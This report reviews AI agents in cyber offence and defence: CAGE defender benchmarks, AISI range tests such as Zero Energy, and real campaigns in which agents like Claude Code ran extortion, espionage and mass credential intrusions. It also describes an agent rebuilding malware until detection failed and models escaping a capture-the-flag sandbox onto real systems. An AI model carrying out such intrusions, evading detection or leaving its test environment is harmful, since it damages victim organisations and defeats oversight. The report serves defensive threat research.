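Language models ease several of these limits. They can read an unfamiliar error message as text, so nobody has to convert it into the fixed set of numbers that a trained policy takes as input. They also aren't limited to a fixed list of actions. Their general knowledge of software serves the same purpose as the recorded examples did for Zennaro and Erdődi's agents, so they don't need 200 episodes to learn to find a weakness before using it.

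Schwartz, Zennaro and Erdődi, and Becker and colleagues trained agents that attacked only in simulators. Language-model agents have also acted outside simulations, most clearly in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

A language-model agent still sees only what it has found so far, and a larger network still gives it more to try. Saika and colleagues add that such agents may refuse to continue partway through a task, which makes them less dependable for authorised testing. They describe reinforcement-learning agents as controllable but brittle. That brittleness applies to small policies trained from scratch in a simulator. AI developers still use reinforcement learning to train language models.

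### Learned defenders

Researchers have trained defending agents in the same way. A defending agent receives alerts from a simulated network and chooses responses, such as inspecting a machine or restoring it from a clean copy. It typically loses points for damage the intruder does and for disruption it causes itself. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop normal traffic.

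The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two required an agent to defend a small company network, and the third required a team of agents to protect a network of drones. The simulated networks are small; *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge as having 13 machines. Agents trained with reinforcement learning won the first two challenges, but *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, judged that neither winner met all its requirements for an automated defender.

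The first winner's worst average loss was 8.09 points over 100 steps, while a defender lost 10 points for every step that an intruder controlled the most important server. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that on average the server was never compromised, but a low average doesn't rule out rare failures. If an intruder had held the server for 50 steps in ten of the 1,000 test episodes, the average loss would have risen by only 5 points.

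According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winning team also trained its system against the attackers used in the challenge, with one policy for each of the two active attackers and a third policy to choose between them. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker it had not been trained against.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested this for the fourth challenge, in which a team of agents defends a larger organisation. They reran the two leading published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got scores close to the published ones. They then changed the simulated attacker so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Some of this sixfold loss would occur with any defender, because the new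 attacker is more destructive, but the results show how much a score depends on the attacker.

Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Rice and colleagues found that the margin of error on each defender's score was about 20 points wide, while less than 5 points separated first and second place. When KEEP was retrained three times with faults in its training program fixed, its final scores were between −190 and −317. The challenge's published scoring tables omit a penalty for restoring machines, which accounted for about 41% of the points KEEP lost in the standard test.

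Language models did worse than defenders trained by reinforcement learning in one comparison on the fourth challenge. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of team against several attackers. The reinforcement-learning team scored −493 on average and the language-model team −2,547, and the language models took about 104 times as long to run. However, the language models had no training for the task, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them how the simulator kept score. Each test had only two episodes, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small one that current models far surpass. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well language models could defend networks now.

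Hicks and colleagues believe that the harder task in learned defence is to describe a real defence problem in a form that an agent can usefully learn from. They do not think better algorithms are the main thing missing. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Organisations automate some responses to intrusions with playbooks, which carry out fixed steps when a known warning sign appears.

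## How well do AI agents break into test networks?

The best AI agents can now take over a simulated company network that security specialists designed to resist intruders, at least when nobody is defending it. In 2024, researchers were testing whether an agent could exploit a single known vulnerability, and GPT-4 rarely could without a public description of the flaw. Testers now use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice or testing, and much larger collections of vulnerabilities.

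### Tests of a single skill

The simplest tests each cover one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code or finding a weakness in a website. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, like the ones Zennaro and Erdődi used. They are easy to score because the agent either returns the hidden flag or doesn't. CyBench, one of the public collections that Siddik reviews, has 40 professional-level challenges.

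The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, grades such tasks by the experience a human would need. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, and models' success rate on them rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Expert-level tasks typically need more than ten years, and no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

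Capture-the-flag tests leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. The player knows that the system contains a flag and a way to reach it, whereas an intruder has to work out which of many machines is worth attacking, combine weaknesses that are useless on their own, and recover when something goes wrong.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks, tests one difficult part of an intrusion. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw, for example by making a program crash, and must turn it into a working exploit. The flaws are in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and in the core of the Linux operating system. In their strongest set-ups, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), according to Siddik. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra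 scored 42.4%. Because the agent is given the triggering input, these scores don't measure how well it finds flaws.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model's training data may have included discussion of the older vulnerabilities, so it could have partly memorised the answers, much as Becker and colleagues' agents memorised where machines were. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Either way, the 39.0% score is a better guide to how the model would do with a flaw that has just become known.

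In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested whether the model could discover zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 14%, 15% and 17%. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since neither model's success rate fell steadily from Easy to Hard. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, which suggests that the most difficult targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra in this set-up.

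Irregular also ran scenarios in which a model had to carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. This is a more lenient measure than an average success rate, since one success in many attempts is enough.

### How AISI measures a time horizon

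A percentage means little unless you know how hard the tasks were, so AISI also estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert needs. Each task tests a single skill. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempted the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. From the success rates, AISI estimated a task length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

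The choice of 80% reliability greatly affects the measured time horizon. If a model solves 95% of five-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 minutes at 80% reliability but an hour at 50%.

Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. If the horizon starts at H<sub>0</sub> and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

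H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/d</sup>.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Part of the revision probably comes from leaving out earlier, slower years, so it does not mean that progress suddenly sped up between November and February. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months as an upper bound, based on progress since early 2023, when models could complete only tasks of less than ten minutes. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

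Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Why the trend is uncertain

AISI can't say exactly how far these two models exceeded the trend. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails, and AISI had almost none. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

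The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps old and new models comparable. Without it, the models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. But the limit also makes the published horizons understate what the models can do. A real attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, and recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget. AISI also ran the models with a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), and a better one would probably raise the scores.

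The human times are uncertain too. AISI has few timings for the six longest tasks, and other experts might be faster or slower than those it timed. The curve is also based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This supports AISI's estimate, since METR used different tasks. But AISI took its method from METR, so a fault in the method could affect both estimates.

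### Networks with a planted route

A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out many dependent steps in a row. In AISI's first two ranges, the agent starts with access to a small, undefended network in which the builders planted a route to the goal. In *The Last Ones*, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 machines. The route has 32 steps, which AISI estimated in April 2026 would take a human 20 hours. The other range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Such systems run physical equipment, such as machinery in factories and power stations.

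The table shows how often each model reached the final goal in these two ranges and in Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---:|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
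| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in reliability have a large effect over 32 steps. If every step had the same chance of success and any failure ended the run, an agent would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten. In practice agents can retry, so a single mistake rarely ends a run, but a modest improvement in reliability can still double the number of complete solutions.

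The count of solved runs doesn't include partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure it, by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones and scoring how far each run gets. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. On a real network, an intruder who got that far might already have valuable data or control of several accounts.

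Ten runs are too few to show a clear difference between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six more than a third of the time. The three successful runs on Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had solved that range before.

These runs could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI set when estimating time horizons. A run of that length produces more text than a model can process at once, so the agent condenses its earlier work as it goes. AISI found that performance would probably have kept improving with a higher limit.

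Planting a route through a test network makes results easier to score, but a real intruder has no guarantee that a route exists. The two AISI ranges also lacked active defenders.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to test whether models could find a route that nobody had put there. The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that its designers had considered in advance how someone might attack it.

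The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, each with its own accounts and machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several of its defences:

- single sign-on, which puts many services behind one central login
- a dedicated workstation for administrators, so that they don't use their powerful accounts on everyday computers
- signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, which makes messages harder to forge or read
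- endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity and can block it.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division. AISI told them only this goal, and no human helped them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

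GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually solve this particular network. It may still fail sometimes, since a model that solved the range 78% of the time would succeed in every run in about one of every twenty sets of twelve.

The Astra models' successes show that the network had at least one route, although none was planted. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant that there was no route to find. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might still have found one with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

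GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this time with the five months AISI spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the network, so they don't indicate how long human attackers would have needed to break into it.

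The models also formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. It may help explain why the Astra models succeeded on a network whose builders had tried to block the standard techniques.

AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in the company's risk framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. Irregular's tests give weaker support for the first, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which solved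 none of the Elite challenges.

### How close are the tests to a defended network?

Zero Energy had no security team, which was its most important omission. Its endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access after being noticed.

How much this matters depends on how often an attack would attract attention. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the intrusion. About 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps, compared with 72% if the chance were 1% per step. Both chances are invented, and the Zero Energy results don't show which is closer to the truth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours would give a watchful security team a chance to intervene, but an agent that expected a response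 might work differently.

A configuration mistake also made the range easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, so they started almost as if they already had a foothold. Real intruders often get a foothold through phishing or a stolen password, so this is a realistic starting point, but the result doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

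Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with those protections and updates might have blocked some of the models' routes, but nobody has tested whether the models would then have found others.

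In other respects, Zero Energy may have been harder than a typical company. It had no employees to deceive, no cloud services and no forgotten old systems, so there were fewer weaknesses to find. The models had no internet access during the test. They also had to take over one division of the network, while a criminal who would be satisfied with any valuable data has more ways to succeed. On the other hand, the network was small, so there was less to explore.

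Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could improve its performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common form of misuse.

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled. OpenAI says that the released version has stricter protections and that only vetted users get broader access for security work. The AISI result is therefore most informative about those users, anyone who gets past the safeguards, and open-weight models, which trail the leading models by some months and whose users can remove safeguards altogether.

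Accidents during testing provide some evidence that these skills work outside test networks. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Siddik describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a capture-the-flag exercise and accessed real organisations' systems. These cases show that agents can get into some real networks, but they don't give a success rate, because the targets weren't a representative sample and nobody tested how many others would have withstood an attack.

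The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience before the models had been tested against active defenders. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. That should show how much of the models' success depended on the access they got by mistake. AISI also plans to test models from other developers, because none has yet had a like-for-like comparison with the two Astra models.

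## What have attackers done with AI agents?

Since 2025, criminals and state-linked groups have used AI agents to break into real organisations. In the most automated cases, the agents did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. The attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software.

### Extortion with a coding agent

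Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. In about a month, the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected login credentials inside victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The operator gave it standing instructions on preferred methods and priorities, but Anthropic says the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

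Anthropic provides the agent, so it was well placed to see how the operator and the agent divided the work, but it could see less of the outcome. It does not name the victims or say whether any paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations made by its own staff. The figure of "at least 17" counts targets, which may include some that the attacker never broke into.

Models can also help attackers without carrying out an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built its main components without Claude.

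### The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which Claude Code worked more independently. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

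The group had built a program that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. After a person entered a target, the agents mapped its network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the data they found. People approved the move from surveying to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

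Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People supplied roughly 3–5% of the time in these examples, excluding the time spent building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

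Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the case showed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would help other organisations find the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up beyond what standard tools could do, or how often people had to intervene. Tiffany Saade, an AI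 researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use a major American model when it could build a private one, and suggested that the group may have wanted people to notice.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This partly answers Beaumont, although the public still can't check the findings. Klein also agreed that the operation was not fully automatic, but estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people without AI. That estimate does not settle Easterly's question, because Anthropic had no similar campaign without AI for comparison.

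Anthropic's best evidence of autonomy is the speed of the requests, which at the peak often came several times a second, too fast for a person to have typed them. But an ordinary scanner can also send requests that quickly, so the speed is not evidence that the agents made good decisions. Anthropic first published a rate of "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.

### The FortiGate campaign

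The next major case involved a much less skilled attacker. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet and often let staff connect remotely. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day.

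The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were reachable from the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The logins had no second factor, so a correct password was enough. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any FortiGate vulnerability.

The attacker found more passwords and a description of the network behind each device in the devices' settings, and used them to get further into each network. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of login credentials. They also tried to reach backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack, because a victim without backups has more reason to pay. AWS did not report that the attacker then used ransomware.

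The attacker used at least two commercial language models throughout the campaign, mainly to write code and give advice. One wrote tools and attack plans with expected success rates and time estimates. The attacker used the other for help inside particular networks. In one case, they gave it a full map of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach more systems.

The models therefore had less control than Claude Code did in the espionage campaign. Much of the scale came from ordinary scripts that the models had written, which could try passwords on thousands of devices without further use of a model.

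Inside the networks, where each step depended on the last, the attacker did much worse. The models produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever the network differed from the plan and could not debug exploits that failed. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures because the victim had patched a service or closed a connection, or the vulnerability did not affect the version in use, and described one victim's main targets as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to easier victims.

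The evidence about what the attacker did is unusually good because the attacker left attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. AWS could therefore read about the attacker's failures as well as the successes.

The evidence about how much AI helped is weaker. AWS believes that a campaign of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team, but mass password guessing needs only simple scripts. The number and variety of custom tools are better evidence, since AWS would normally expect them to come from a well-resourced development team. But many of the tools were crude, and AWS found that the main one failed on unusual inputs.

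The number of affected organisations is also uncertain, because some groups of devices apparently belonged to a single large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. Field Effect's *Low‑skill threat actor leverages AI in FortiGate intrusion activity* (2026) dates AWS's report to 20 February, two days after the last recorded activity, so AWS had little time to find out what happened to the victims.

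### A zero-day exploit probably written with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a zero-day in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attacker also needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's developer to disclose the vulnerability and may have stopped the campaign before the criminals used the exploit.

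Google has high confidence that a model helped to find the vulnerability and write the exploit. The exploit's code had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote or tidied the code, but a person could have found the vulnerability and then asked a model for an exploit.

Google cites the type of mistake as evidence that AI helped find the vulnerability. The developer had built in an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second factor. Language models can notice such contradictions by working out what a program is supposed to do, while conventional testing tools mainly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but human reviewers can find logical mistakes too. Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it probably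 had no usage records to settle the matter.

Google also saw attackers give models a more active role. A group with suspected links to China ran two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose between survey tools and checked possible vulnerabilities, but Google does not report a successful break-in. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to a model and performs the taps and swipes the model returns. Most attackers used language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

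### An agent that failed while its operator succeeded

In another case from 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran an agent on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and also broke into systems by hand. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, recovered files belonging to the attacker.

In a session on 7 May, the agent started with a publicly known vulnerability. It found 84 machines running the affected product, one of which had a vulnerable version, but that machine lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then checked how many exposed machines ran each of ten other types of software and chose one of these types as its new target. It sampled roughly 100 of the about 25,000 exposed machines running that software in China and probed about 40. Three had vulnerable versions, but none met another condition the exploit required. Unit 42 recovered no instructions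 that the operator gave after the initial task.

Meanwhile, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 machines in manual campaigns. These results can't be fairly compared with the agent's, because the agent and the attacker targeted different vulnerabilities. The attacker may also have had AI help with the manual attacks, since Unit 42 found signs of a coding agent in the folders used to develop exploits.

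The agent adapted by abandoning a dead end and choosing a more promising target, which an ordinary scanner would not do. Unit 42 argues that the agent only narrowly failed, because machines with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable. But real intruders often face systems that don't meet an exploit's conditions, and the agent found no way past this obstacle. Unit 42 also says the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes, an estimate that seems high for some searches and checks on about 40 machines.

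The agent also exposed its operator. In response to a command, it started a file server in the operator's main folder, which put login keys, target lists and records of its own attacks online.

### Larger operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several cases, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, and the attackers took large amounts of data. The table shows five of the cases.

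| Attackers | Main work of the agents | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator with suspected state links | Running phishing campaigns, rebuilding malware and sorting stolen data | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Exploring victims' systems and copying data | Took data on about 200 customers of one software provider |
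| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for new vulnerabilities and surveying networks | Targeted about 50 organisations |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Surveying and attacking AI companies | Attacked about 30 companies in four days |
| French-speaking political activist | Surveying targets, reviewing code and checking findings | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |

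Some of these attacks were fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, attackers stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Stolen login tokens, like stolen session cookies, can let an intruder in without a password.

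The Russian-speaking operator used agents to monitor whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around new detection rules faster than defenders write them.

One system run by the Chinese-speaking group produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a security product, but Anthropic does not say that all of the system's findings were real.

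The attacker who targeted AI companies had a more ambitious goal, access to an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. But they stole login keys for AI services from other companies, as did the activist and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates. These keys let an attacker run agents at someone else's expense and make the activity look like the victim's.

People generally still chose the targets, reviewed the findings and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. More autonomous agents let attackers pursue more victims at lower cost. The harm to each victim also depended on what data the victim held and what the attacker did with it.

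Anthropic says none of the operations depended on a type of attack new to defenders, although the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Mythos-class models.

Other sources support part of this account. Microsoft had already described the technique that the Russian-speaking operator used to reach hotel guests through Wi-Fi providers, and Anthropic says its attribution fits public reports on a known Russian espionage group. Other details are less certain. For example, Anthropic reports the criminals' claim that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but does not confirm it.

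### Ready-made agent frameworks

Klein had called the framework the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign, but by 2026 attackers could download a framework instead of building their own. Anthropic found that several of the operations it disrupted used publicly available frameworks or modified versions of them.

In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026), Google and its security business Mandiant advised organisations on dealing with attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks for highly automated intrusions. They describe these frameworks as penetration-testing tools, so attackers are again using software intended for authorised testers. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Unit 42, November 2026), Dekel and Fakterman tracked campaigns that used autonomous agents to automate intrusions on several platforms. The agents used standard tools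 but left distinctive traces, which could help defenders recognise them.

Attackers also draw on published research. AWS found that the FortiGate attacker's plans referred to academic work on offensive AI agents.

A free framework saves an attacker much of the work the espionage group had to do, but it does not guarantee access to a target. The agent in Unit 42's earlier case also used a ready-made framework and did not break into anything.

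### Which stages do attackers use AI for?

Individual cases don't show what most misuse looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. The activity covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from surveying a target to damaging its systems, but some uses of AI were much more common than others.

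| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Evading defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malicious programs and making them harder to detect. Only 54 used it to move through a victim's network, possibly because few attackers get that far. Anthropic may also have banned some people while they were still preparing, so the figure may understate how many would have gone on to use AI inside a network.

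Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, since the share would also rise if the company got better at finding the riskier accounts.

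The techniques changed less. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. Use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers' use of AI therefore seems to have shifted slightly towards the later stages of an intrusion.

Accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The gap partly reflects how the score is calculated, since it gives weight to how much the model contributed and how much harm could result.

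The number of techniques an attacker uses is now a poor guide to their skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, though some low-risk accounts used at least as many techniques. Anthropic attributes the group's higher score to how it linked techniques together so that agents could carry out most of an attack. MITRE's catalogue lists individual techniques and had no entry for that kind of coordination.

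Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because there was enough information to identify the techniques used, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts that Anthropic banned. People who asked a few vague questions, or hid most of their work, are probably underrepresented.

### How reliable are the reports?

Each company sees only part of what attackers do with AI. Anthropic can study attackers who use Claude, but not what they do with other models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no usage records with any AI developer. Security firms may still find such attackers through their servers or victims, but they often have to infer what the AI did from the code and files left behind.

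Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Such reports can show that a kind of attack has happened, but not what share of attacks involve agents. An increase in reports also doesn't prove that such attacks are increasing at the same rate, because companies may be looking harder.

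Careless attackers are easier to catch. AWS and Unit 42 learned so much because one attacker left files on an open server and another attacker's agent exposed its operator's files. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attackers are careless, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only 5% of the others. They would catch 50 careless attackers and 45 careful ones, so more than half of the known attackers would be careless, compared with a tenth of all attackers.

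This bias could make agents look less effective than they are, since careless attackers may also be worse at using them. But companies prefer to publish striking cases, which makes agents look more effective. There is no good way to tell from the published reports which effect is larger.

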